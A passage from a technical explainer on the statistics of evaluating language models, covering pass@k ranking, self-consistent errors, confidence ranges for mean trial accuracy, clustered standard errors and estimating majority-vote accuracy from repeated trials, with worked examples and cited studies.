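Pass@k can also need many trials before it ranks models reliably. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models 80 times on four mathematics contests. On one contest, the ranking by average accuracy settled after about 27 trials, while rankings by pass@k took about 48. The comparison favours the average somewhat, because the ranking they treated as correct was based on average accuracy over all 80 trials. They recommend a score that estimates the average success probability and ranks models in the same order as mean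 trial accuracy.

### Agreement between trials is weak evidence of correctness

Someone using a model can't measure q, the probability that it answers their question correctly, because they don't know the correct answer. Repeating the request shows only whether the answers agree. They agree when q is near 1, but also when the model makes the same mistake almost every time.

In the twenty-scenario example, all five trials agreed on 12 scenarios, and the shared answer was right on 10 of them. A user who trusted only unanimous answers would be right 83% of the time, compared with 74% across all trials. In the other eight scenarios, where the trials disagreed, 60% of trials were correct. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but unanimous answers can also be wrong.

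Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. For each wrong greedy answer, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve in this way, a check based on repetition misses a larger share of their remaining errors.

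Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that flags an answer when repeated samples differ in meaning. It ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time for inconsistent errors and 36% to 54% of the time for self-consistent ones, where guessing gives 50%. The low figures for self-consistent errors follow largely from the definition, since the samples do not differ on these errors.

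Asking a different model helps more. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But different models can still make the same mistake. Wind and colleagues combined models in four groups of three. On questions asked without supporting material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option 5.9% of the time on average, which accounted for roughly a third of the groups' errors.

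The main experiment in the same clinical study covered 34 downloadable models, and a radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay. The study measured accuracy from one greedy answer per question, but used repeated samples, usually 20, to find the majority answer and compute a confidence score. The score is 1 when every sample agrees and falls as the answers spread out. A majority answer counted as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky and had a score of at least 0.80. With four options and 20 samples, that score requires at least 19 matching answers.

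Without supporting material, the models averaged 73.5% accuracy. They chose a high-risk wrong option on 12.0% of questions, and their majority answer was dangerously overconfident on 8.0%. Average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. A hospital that accepted only answers with strong agreement would still accept most of the dangerous ones. On one question, all 34 models were wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk option.

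Higher accuracy did not always reduce these errors. Moving from simple document retrieval to a multi-step research process raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. In the smaller experiment with eight models, majority voting lowered the rate of high-risk errors by at most half a percentage point.

The exact rates depend on one radiologist's judgement of risk. A second, less experienced radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The confidence scores, which don't depend on those labels, were also close, at 94.9% for correct answers and 86.8% for incorrect ones.

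### What must stay the same between test and use

A rate measured in a test applies to a product only if the product runs the same system on the same kind of cases. Liu's analysis fixes the model, the method of calling it, the population of cases and the method of marking answers, and treats a new version of a model as a new system. The wording of the request may vary if the test and the product both draw it at random from the same set.

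The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In the clinical study, placing an expert's short explanation before each question raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. The expert knew the correct answers when writing the explanations, so no hospital could expect 94.1% in practice.

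The settings include the computer an agent works on, as well as the temperature and the length limit. Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points on a coding test between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

The mix of cases affects the rate even when nothing about the system changes. If the twenty-scenario test had the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions, its user could weight each kind by its share of real requests. Suppose 20% of requests resemble the scenarios at 1, 30% those at 0.8, 40% those at 0.4 and 10% those at 0. The expected accuracy of a single call is then

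0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.60

compared with 74% in the test. The mix can also differ by design. Anthropic suggests that developers begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Such a test is good for finding faults, but its score will probably understate how often the agent succeeds on ordinary requests.

Wind and colleagues advise hospitals to measure errors on their own cases and to repeat the measurement after a model upgrade before recording the upgrade as a safety improvement.

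## Confidence ranges for mean trial accuracy

Five trials give only a rough estimate of a scenario's success probability, as do twenty scenarios of how a model would do on similar ones. A 95% confidence range shows how rough the estimate is. The method for calculating it produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, which requires wider ranges when there is less data.

### One scenario with five trials

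A model that answers a scenario correctly in all five trials may still have a success probability (q) below 1. If q were 0.8, the model would get all five right about a third of the time. The 95% Wilson range for five correct trials out of five is about 57% to 100%. For three out of five, it is 23% to 88%, so we can't tell from that result whether q is above one half. When there are two possible answers, q must be above one half for a majority vote over many trials to be reliably correct.

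E. B. Wilson published the method in 1927. For an observed share p of correct trials out of N, with z = 1.96 for a 95% range, the two ends are

[p + z²/(2N) ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

If the success probability is q, the share of correct trials has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/N). The formula gives the Wilson range, which contains every q within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed share. If all five of five trials are correct, the observed share is 1, so 1 − q must be at most 1.96 √(q(1 − q)/5). Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − q gives 1 − q ≤ 0.768q, so q must be at least 1/1.768, or 57%.

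The more common normal approximation is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N), which computes the standard deviation from the observed share p in place of the unknown q. If all five of five trials are correct, the standard deviation is zero and the range is the single point 100%. If three of five are correct, the range extends past 100%.

| Correct trials out of 5 | Normal approximation, % | Wilson, % | Beta posterior, % |
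|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 to 100 | 57 to 100 | 54 to 99.6 |
| 4 | 45 to 115 | 38 to 96 | 36 to 96 |
| 3 | 17 to 103 | 23 to 88 | 22 to 88 |

The last column shows a Bayesian alternative. It first assumes that every q between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then weights each q by how well it predicts the results. After s correct and f wrong trials, the weights follow a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and the range is its middle 95%. For five out of five, the probability that q is below x is x⁶, which equals 2.5% at x = 0.54, so the range starts at 0.54. Given the starting assumption, q has a 95% probability of lying in the range. The 95% in a confidence range is not the probability that q lies in the range calculated from a single set of data, although readers often interpret it that way.

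### How often the normal approximation fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often each method's range contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Ranges from the bootstrap, which redraws the observed results at random with repeats, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Beta ranges came close to 95% at every size.

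The normal range does much worse with five trials. If q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the normal range contains it only 64% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the Wilson range. A third of the results are then five out of five or none out of five, for which the normal range is a single point.

The Beta method did well partly because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Beta ranges generally did no worse than the normal ones. The Wilson method needs no assumption about the distribution of q, but it is approximate. A scenario with a q of 0.5 gives five correct trials out of five about 3% of the time, yet the Wilson range for that result excludes 0.5. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a range of 48% to 100% for the same result. It guarantees at least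 95% coverage for every q, but its ranges are usually wider than necessary.

Bowyer and colleagues object to the normal approximation only for small tests, and agree that it works with thousands of questions. Miller recommends it for tests in general, reasoning that averages of many independent scores closely follow a normal distribution.

### Two kinds of noise in a test's score

Mean trial accuracy on a whole test varies for two reasons. A different set of scenarios would have different success probabilities (scenario-selection noise), and new trials on the same scenarios would give different results (trial noise). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise.

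Miller derives the size of each part. One trial on a scenario, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of q(1 − q). The average of K independent trials has a variance of q(1 − q)/K. The scenario's q also varies, because the tester could have picked another scenario, and this adds Var(q). The two variances add up because trial errors average zero whatever q is. Averaging over n independently chosen scenarios then divides the total by n:

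Var(mean trial accuracy) = [Var(q) + (average of q(1 − q)) / K] / n

More trials reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both. In terms of the correctness correlation ρ and the average success probability μ, the same formula is

Var(mean trial accuracy) = μ(1 − μ) [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] / n

Even with unlimited trials per scenario, the variance of mean trial accuracy cannot fall below ρ times its value with a single trial. Repeating an all-or-nothing test (ρ = 1) adds no precision, while on a uniform test (ρ = 0) a second trial of the same scenario adds as much precision as a trial of a new one.

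Take Miller's test on which q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(q) is 1/12 and the average of q(1 − q) is 1/6, so a single run has a variance of 1/4 per scenario. With K trials, the variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 of the single-run figure:

| Trials per scenario | Variance, compared with one trial | Width of the range, compared with one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
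| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

A second trial cuts the variance by a third, but adding more trials can never cut it by more than two thirds in total. The width of the range depends on the square root of the variance, so it shrinks more slowly. Doubling the number of scenarios would halve the variance, which is more than doubling the trials on each scenario would do.

If only the number of trials is limited, it is therefore best to use a different scenario for each trial. In a test like Miller's with 100 trials, the standard error (the standard deviation of the score) is 5.0 percentage points for 100 scenarios run once each and 7.6 points for 20 scenarios run five times each.

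### What repetition gains in practice

Zhang and colleagues ran four open models 50 times on each of four tests and published the standard errors. Compared with a single greedy run, 50 trials reduced the standard error by 9% for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, from 0.44 to 0.40 points, but by half for Ministral 8B on the reasoning test MuSR, from 1.82 to 0.91. These figures assume that the trials are independent, but Llama 3.1 8B's uneven runs on GSM8K give reason to doubt that.

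Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated trials can narrow the confidence range. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed all five trials or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little trial noise to remove. Compared with a single run, unlimited trials could narrow the range by only 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. After five trials, trial noise made up 6.4% of the median model's remaining variance.

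The low temperature probably contributed to this result. Zhou and colleagues warn that the result may not hold at the higher temperatures common in repeated testing, or on tests with more problems of medium difficulty.

Repetition can still be worthwhile when scenarios are expensive to write and check. If a new scenario costs c and a trial costs t, Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise test for a given budget uses about

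K = √[(average of q(1 − q) / Var(q)) × (c / t)]

trials per scenario. With the ratio of the two variances in their data, about 0.28, five trials are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a trial. A second trial also has a use apart from precision, because a single run can't show how much of the variation is trial noise. In their data, two or three trials per problem were enough for a reasonable estimate.

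### Three ranges for the same twenty scenarios

In the twenty-scenario example, the model was right in 74 of 100 trials. Ten scenarios had five correct trials out of five, four had four, four had two and two had none. Three common calculations give different ranges around 74%:

| Calculation | Standard error, points | 95% range | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial noise only | 3.2 | 74 ± 6 | What would the model average on these 20 scenarios over unlimited reruns? |
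| 100 trials treated as independent | 4.4 | 74 ± 9 | Neither |
| Spread of the 20 scenario scores | 7.7 | 74 ± 15 | What would it average on all scenarios of this kind? |

The first calculation keeps the scenarios fixed. For a scenario with an observed share p of correct trials, p(1 − p)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the variance of its mean accuracy. This is 0.04 for the scenarios at 0.8, 0.06 for those at 0.4 and zero for the rest. These add up to 0.40 over all twenty scenarios, and dividing by 20² gives a variance of 0.001 for the overall mean. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.2 points. This estimate is uncertain, because some of the twelve scenarios with no variation in five trials may have a q other than 0 or 1.

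The third calculation treats the twenty scenarios as a sample. Their scores (1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0) have a sample variance of 0.118. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 7.7 points. This already includes trial noise, which makes the observed scores more spread out than the true success probabilities. A range of ±15 points, about two standard errors, is slightly too narrow because the variance is estimated from only twenty scores. The t-distribution corrects for this and gives ±16 points.

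The middle calculation uses the usual formula for a proportion, √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100), which treats the 100 trials as if they came from 100 different scenarios. They came from twenty scenarios with five trials each, and five trials on one scenario give much less information about other scenarios than single trials on five scenarios would. The range is therefore too narrow for a claim about new scenarios. It is also too wide for a claim about these twenty, because it includes the differences between easy and hard scenarios, which stay the same in every rerun.

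In the variance formula, treating all trials as independent divides Var(q) by nK. Var(q) should be divided by n when the range is for new scenarios and left out when it is for the same scenarios. Zhou and colleagues found similar errors. With five trials per problem, the pooled range was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, testing coding models on 26 C++ tasks, four times each. One model solved an average of 11.25 tasks, or 43%, on its first attempt. They redrew whole tasks at random to obtain a 95% range of 7.5 to 15 tasks, or 29% to 58%. Treating the 104 trials as independent would have given a narrower range of about 34% to 53%.

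In the twenty-scenario test, even unlimited trials on the same scenarios would narrow the range for new scenarios only from about ±15 to ±14. Adding twenty more scenarios with the same mix of results and five trials each would narrow it to ±11.

### Choosing between the two valid ranges

Which confidence range to use depends on what the score is for. A developer who reruns a fixed set of scenarios every night to detect faults needs the range for those scenarios, while a customer who wants to know how a model will handle future requests needs the wider range. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

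The range of ±6 describes the model's long-run average on the twenty scenarios. Someone who repeats the five runs will get a score with trial noise of its own, so the range for that new score is wider by a factor of √2, or about ±9. (It matches the range from treating all trials as independent only by coincidence.) Blackwell and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of range, called a prediction interval. They calculate it from the standard deviation of whole-run scores, s. For a future average over the same number of runs K, it is

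mean ± t × s × √(2/K)

where t comes from the t-distribution and is 2.78 for five runs. Using whole runs has an advantage when something disturbs many scenarios at once, such as a fault in the service. The disturbance then shows up in the differences between runs, whereas the calculation from individual scenarios assumes that their errors are independent. With only five runs, however, s is a rough estimate.

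On 5,760 questions about compass directions, Blackwell and colleagues needed at most four runs to get a prediction interval less than one percentage point wide for every model but one. An interval this narrow means that another tester would get nearly the same score on the same questions, but it does not show how the models would do on other questions about directions.

### Scenarios written in related groups

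The range for new scenarios assumes that the tester chose each scenario independently. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten about different passages.

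Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For each scenario, the tester subtracts the test's average from the scenario's score. For every pair of scenarios in the same group, the product of these differences then adds to the variance:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on scenario i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scenarios in the same group. When scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most products are positive and the adjusted standard error is larger than SE, but when the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the error barely changes.

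If the twenty scenarios were ten pairs, each made up of two versions of the same case with the same score, the test would contain only ten independent cases, and the range would grow from ±15 to ±21.

Miller measured the effect on three tests using Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error, points | Clustered error, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
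| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

With an error three times as large, the 9,622 questions in DROP give an estimate only about as precise as 1,000 independent questions would. The ratio between the errors is much smaller for RACE-H. This ratio depends on both the number of questions per passage, which is about three in RACE-H and 16 in DROP, and how strongly scores within a passage are correlated.

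If each group has m scenarios and scores within a group have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)r). The same formula applies to repeated trials on one scenario, with K in place of m and the correctness correlation in place of r. The pooled calculation for the twenty scenarios ignores this correlation, so its range is too narrow. With K = 5 and a correlation of about 0.5, the factor is 1.7, which turns ±9 into ±15.

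Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how badly ordinary ranges can fail. The experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school mathematics question from one template. A small Qwen model answered each problem 64 times, and each simulated test used 100 problems with 16 of those trials on each. Only the number of templates changed:

| Templates and variants | Standard deviation of the score, points | Ordinary 95% ranges that contain the true score, % | Ranges from redrawing whole templates, % |
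|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 | 99 | 98 |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92 | 97 |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69 | 93 |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51 | 85 |

The ordinary ranges stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the real variation more than tripled. Part of that growth comes from the design, because testing 100 of the 250 available templates made the score in the first row unusually stable.

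Methods that account for groups need enough groups. With ten templates, redrawing whole templates still gave ranges that were too narrow. Qiu also tested samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks came from two projects, redrawing whole projects gave ranges that contained the true score only 53% of the time. When they came from one project, the ranges never contained the true score, because every redraw gave the same 40 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found in simulations that clustered standard errors were too small on small tests.

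Qiu estimated the correlation from earlier results and widened the ordinary range by the factor above. For mean trial accuracy on the concentrated tests, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. The correction requires suitable earlier data, and it can't show whether ten templates represent the full range of problems.

### Shares of the noise in a voice-agent test

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of variation in a test of voice agents, which carry out customers' requests by phone. A second AI system plays the caller in 213 scenarios about airline bookings, staff services and technical support. For four agents, the researchers ran five trials per scenario. Software checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state, and language models judge other qualities. The researchers repeated each of those judgments three times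 to measure the judges' inconsistency.

| What the test measures | Scenario, % of variance | Trial, % of variance | Judge, % of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 33–47 | 53–67 | no judge |
| Faithfulness to rules and facts | 21–42 | 40–65 | 14–21 |
| Progress of the conversation | 4–21 | 54–59 | 23–37 |
| Conciseness | 8–26 | 42–57 | 30–38 |

The ranges cover the four agents, and the analysis leaves out average differences between the three subject areas. Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that trials are the main source of variation. This is true of a single conversation but not of the published task-completion scores, which average five trials per scenario. Averaging divides the trial share by five and leaves the scenario share unchanged. For the agent with 42.4% of its variance from scenarios and 57.6% from trials, this leaves 42.4 parts from scenarios and 11.5 from trials.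 Across the four agents, trial noise makes up only 18% to 29% of the variance in the five-trial score.

Repeating trials still narrows the confidence range more here than in Zhou's coding test. Unlimited trials could narrow the range for task completion by about 31% to 42% compared with a single run, versus 14% for the median coding model. A phone call can vary in more ways because both the caller and the agent can change their wording between trials.

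Bogavelli and colleagues underestimate trial noise when they argue that three trials are enough. They repeatedly drew three of the five recorded trials and found that the middle 95% of task-completion scores spanned 3.4 points for the median agent. But any two such draws share at least one trial, which reduces the variation between them, and drawing all five each time would show no variation. After correcting for this overlap, the span for three new trials is about 5.4 points. It would be about 8 points for their tests with background noise and accents, which used only 90 of the scenarios.

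Repeating the judgments shows only how often they change. A judge that makes the same mistake every time adds no variance, so Bogavelli and colleagues also compared the judges with human raters. The judges agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

A confidence range covers only what varied in the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds prompt wording as a source of variation, alongside scenarios and trials. If every trial uses the same wording, running more trials can't show how much the score would change with another equally reasonable wording. Testing several wordings and averaging the results reduces the noise from wording. The paper treats temperature, model and scoring method differently, as choices whose effect testers should report next to the score.

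## Estimating majority-vote accuracy from few trials

A majority vote reduces the five trials on a scenario to a single result, right or wrong, and discards how close the vote was. The majority-vote score from a small test is therefore often less certain than the mean trial accuracy from the same answers.

### Why the score changes on a rerun

Suppose that the observed shares in the twenty-scenario example are the true success probabilities, and that the tester repeats the whole test with five new trials on each scenario. As before, a vote of five is right 94.2% of the time on the scenarios at 0.8 and 31.7% of the time on those at 0.4, so it would score 75% on average, not the observed 70%:

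(10 + 4 × 0.942 + 4 × 0.317) / 20 = 0.75

A vote that is right with probability P has a variance of P(1 − P). This is 0.0546 for the scenarios at 0.8 and 0.2167 for those at 0.4, so the variance of the total is

4 × 0.0546 + 4 × 0.2167 = 1.085

The standard deviation is 1.04 scenarios, or 5.2 percentage points. About a quarter of reruns would score 70% again, 37% would score 75%, and 24% would score 80%.

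For mean trial accuracy, each scenario contributes its share of correct trials, which has a variance of q(1 − q)/5. This is 0.032 at 0.8 and 0.048 at 0.4. The eight mixed scenarios add up to 0.32, and the square root is 0.57 scenarios, or 2.8 points. (The trial noise of 3.2 points in the previous section is slightly larger because that estimate allows for the shares themselves coming from only five trials.)

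The extra noise in the vote comes from scenarios with a q near one half:

| Success probability q | Chance that two votes of five disagree, % | Standard deviation of one vote, points | Standard deviation of the share correct in five trials, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 22 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 43 | 47 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 23 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 3 | 10 |

The vote is noisier than the share correct when q is between about 0.15 and 0.85, and less noisy outside that range. A vote score can therefore be very stable on a test where the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* notes that averaging the trials reduces the noise without changing the average score, whereas voting changes the average score and leaves some of the noise between runs.

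The observed 70% is an unbiased estimate of five-vote accuracy because it comes from one real vote of five on each scenario. The 75% is not a correction to it. It comes from putting the observed shares from five trials into the vote formula as if they were exact, and this method is biased. If q is 0.8, it gives 87% on average, well below the true 94%. If q is 0.4, it gives 36% instead of 32%.

Robert Nowak's *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) examines a similar shortcut for measuring how consistently a model answers the same prompt. The shortcut is most biased when two answers are equally likely, because chance makes one of them look more common. When the total number of calls is limited, Nowak's analysis supports increasing the number of prompts and the number of repeats at the same rate. To estimate mean trial accuracy, however, it is best to use each call on a new scenario.

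A claim about new scenarios must also account for uncertainty from the choice of these twenty. Each scenario gives one majority-vote pass or fail, so the Wilson formula applies. For 14 passes out of 20, the 95% range is about 48% to 85%. This range already includes trial noise, which accounts for about 29% of the variance if each scenario's observed share of correct trials is its true probability. For mean trial accuracy, trial noise accounts for 12% of the variance.

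### Close votes in a contest with 1,000 questions

Xiao (2026), in *Route-Verify-Vote*, measured how often close votes change when more answers are added. The test was a reasoning contest with four options per question. Any number of options could be correct, and a model had to choose exactly the right set. One model answered each of the 1,000 questions 16 times. Its single runs averaged 70.7% accuracy, and its most common answer was correct on 74.6% of the questions.

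All 16 answers agreed on 457 questions. On 201 others, the leading answer was ahead by six votes or fewer. Xiao collected 16 more answers to each of these 201 questions and added them to the vote, which changed the winning answer on 33 of them. The winner changed on 29 of the 90 questions where the lead had been at most two votes, and on 4 of the other 111.

Some changes corrected an error and others replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so their effects on the overall score partly cancelled out. Even if all 33 had been in the same direction, the score would have moved by only 3.3 points. But half of the answers in each enlarged vote came from the original 16, so an entirely new vote of 16 would probably have changed more results.

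Larger votes gave steadier scores. The standard deviation was 0.81 points for single runs, 0.32 points for five repetitions of a 32-answer vote, and 0.10 points for votes with 512 answers. The mean score of 32 independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points (0.81 divided by the square root of 32), less than half that of the 32-answer vote.

### Averaging the vote over all subsets

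A tester with more trials than the vote requires can make better use of them. Five trials contain ten different sets of three, and a three-vote score can average the results of all ten instead of using only the first three trials. If c of K trials on a scenario are correct, the share of subsets of size k in which the vote is right is

Σ C(c, j) C(K − c, k − j) / C(K, k), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

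The numerator counts the subsets with j correct trials and k − j wrong ones. Liu used this formula for the yes-or-no tests.

In the twenty-scenario example, any three trials from a scenario with four correct out of five include at least two correct ones, so the vote is always right. For a scenario with two correct out of five, only three of the ten subsets contain both, so the vote is right 30% of the time. The three-vote score is

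(10 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 76%

The same 100 answers therefore give an accuracy of 74% for one trial, 76% for a vote of three and 70% for a vote of five. This method doesn't improve the five-vote estimate, because five trials contain only one set of five.

If the observed shares are again the true probabilities, averaging over subsets substantially reduces rerun noise:

| Score | Trials per scenario | Standard deviation on reruns, points |
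|---|---|---|
| Vote of 3, once | 3 | 5.7 |
| Vote of 3, averaged over 10 subsets | 5 | 3.8 |
| Vote of 5, once | 5 | 5.2 |
| Vote of 5, average of two separate votes | 10 | 3.7 |
| Vote of 5, averaged over 252 subsets | 10 | 3.0 |

The 252 subsets overlap heavily, so their votes are far from independent. Using all of them still reduces the noise, because the result no longer depends on which trials happened to be grouped together.

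### Counting the wrong answers as well

With more than two possible answers, the tester also needs to know how many trials gave each wrong answer. Suppose five trials on a scenario gave the correct answer twice, wrong answer A twice and wrong answer B once. There are ten subsets of three trials. The correct answer wins in the three subsets that contain both correct trials. Four subsets contain one trial of each answer, and the correct answer wins a third of those ties. It loses in the other three subsets. Plurality accuracy on this scenario is (3 + 4/3)/10, or 43%.

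If a log records only that two of five trials were correct, majority-vote accuracy can only be estimated as a range. The estimate would be 30% if all three wrong trials gave the same answer and 50% if they gave three different answers.

Gui and colleagues derive such ranges for any number of trials and show how much each extra piece of information narrows them. The SuperGPQA ranges described earlier were 16 to 33 points wide. Adding the number of unreadable answers narrowed them to 11 to 21 points, because it ruled out the possibility that every failed trial had cast no vote. Adding the number of options on each question narrowed them further, to 8 to 14 points, since a question with ten options has at most nine wrong answers. For questions with only two options, these records are enough to calculate the exact figure.

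The same logs are seldom enough to determine whether a larger vote would do better. A simple method compares the best case for a vote over 9 answers with the worst case for a vote over 17, or the reverse, but the two cases may be incompatible because one needs the wrong answers to be concentrated and the other needs them to be scattered. Gui and colleagues considered only arrangements of wrong answers that applied to both votes. They could then determine whether the larger vote helped or hurt on 25% of 14,400 combinations of model and question, compared with 2% for the simple method. They could not determine the average effect for any of the four model configurations, because the gains in the complete logs were only 0.2 to 0.6 points, too small to detect from the incomplete ones.

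When a log includes the count of every answer, the Plurality-U method calculates the exact average over all subsets without listing them. For each possible number of correct trials in the subset, r, it goes through the wrong answers one at a time. At each step, it counts the ways to add trials so that no wrong answer has more than r votes, and tracks how many wrong answers have exactly r. It then adds up the correct answer's wins for every r, counting ties as fractions of a win, and divides by the total number of subsets.

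If the trials are independent, this average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in a new vote, and its variance is never higher than that of the result from one randomly chosen subset. Computing it was also faster than drawing 2,000 random subsets in 14 of 15 timing comparisons. The exception was a mathematics test with many different wrong answers and 33 trials per vote.

The exact method requires a consistent grouping of answers, but mathematical software can match answer A with B and B with C without matching A with C. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports subset-averaged votes from 8 to 64 stored answers per problem and handles this inconsistency by regrouping the answers within each subset. It uses every subset when there are at most 65,536 and a fixed sample of 16,384 subsets when there are more.

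### Why K trials reveal nothing certain beyond K votes

Averaging over subsets works only for votes no larger than the number of trials recorded. Adding scenarios doesn't remove this limit, even if every scenario has two answers and the trials are independent. Comparing two tests shows why. The first is the mixed test from earlier, in which q is 0.8 on half the scenarios and 0.4 on the other half. In the second, q is 0.2 on one eighth of the scenarios, 0.6 on three quarters and 1 on the remaining eighth.

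With three trials per scenario, both tests give three correct trials on 28.8% of scenarios, two on 33.6%, one on 26.4% and none on 11.2%. A tester could run a million scenarios with three trials each and still be unable to tell the tests apart. But their majority-vote accuracies, in percent, differ from five votes onward:

| Trials in the vote | Mixed test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
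| 3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| 7 | 62.8 | 66.2 |
| 17 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| Limit | 50.0 | 87.5 |

If each trial on a scenario is correct with probability q, the chance that all three trials are correct is q³, and the chances of zero, one or two correct trials also depend only on q, q² and q³. Three trials per scenario are therefore enough to estimate the averages of q, q² and q³ over the test. The accuracy of a vote of three is the average of 3q² − 2q³, so it can be estimated from these averages. The accuracy of a vote of five also depends on the averages of q⁴ and q⁵, which can't be estimated from three trials.

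Liu proves that K trials per scenario determine the accuracy of every majority vote of up to K trials. For each increase in vote size beyond that, such as from five trials to seven when K is five, two tests can have identical K-trial results but different changes in accuracy. Testing more scenarios makes the estimates for votes of up to K trials more precise, but it doesn't determine how accuracy changes for larger votes.

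Forecasting a larger vote therefore requires an assumption about how q varies. One of Liu's models assumes that scenario difficulty follows a bell curve and fits the curve to two trials per scenario. Across the 18 yes-or-no settings, its forecasts for three and five votes were off by about 0.2 points on average. A second model, which assumes the most spread-out distribution consistent with the same data, was off by 1.0 and 1.2 points. These results don't show how well either model would predict a vote of 50.

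### Limits from two trials per scenario

Two trials can bound three-vote accuracy but can't determine it. On two-answer scenarios, Liu measures μ, the chance that one trial is correct, and ν, the chance that both trials are correct. These are the averages of q and q² across scenarios, where q is the chance that a trial on a given scenario is correct. Three-vote accuracy is 3ν − 2m, where m is the unknown average of q³.

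The limits on m come from expressions that can't be negative. For any number a, q(q − a)² is at least zero, so its average, m − 2aν + a²μ, is too. Choosing a = ν/μ gives the strongest result, which is that m is at least ν²/μ. The same argument with (1 − q)(q − b)² gives an upper limit on m. Three-vote accuracy must then lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ

For the mixed test, μ is 0.6 and ν is 0.4, so three-vote accuracy must lie between 60.0% and 66.7%. The true value is 62.4%. No narrower limits are possible from μ and ν alone, because the two hypothetical tests described earlier reach them. Both tests have the same mean and correctness correlation as the mixed test, but one gains nothing from three votes and the other gains 6.7 points.

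The lower limit implies that three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with exactly one correct trial are more than twice as common as pairs with both trials wrong. This is the same as a wrong trial being followed by a correct one more than half the time, because half of the pairs with exactly one correct trial have the wrong one first. In the mixed test, exactly one trial is correct in 40% of pairs and both are wrong in 20%. The ratio is exactly two, so the rule doesn't guarantee a gain, although accuracy does rise by 2.4 points.

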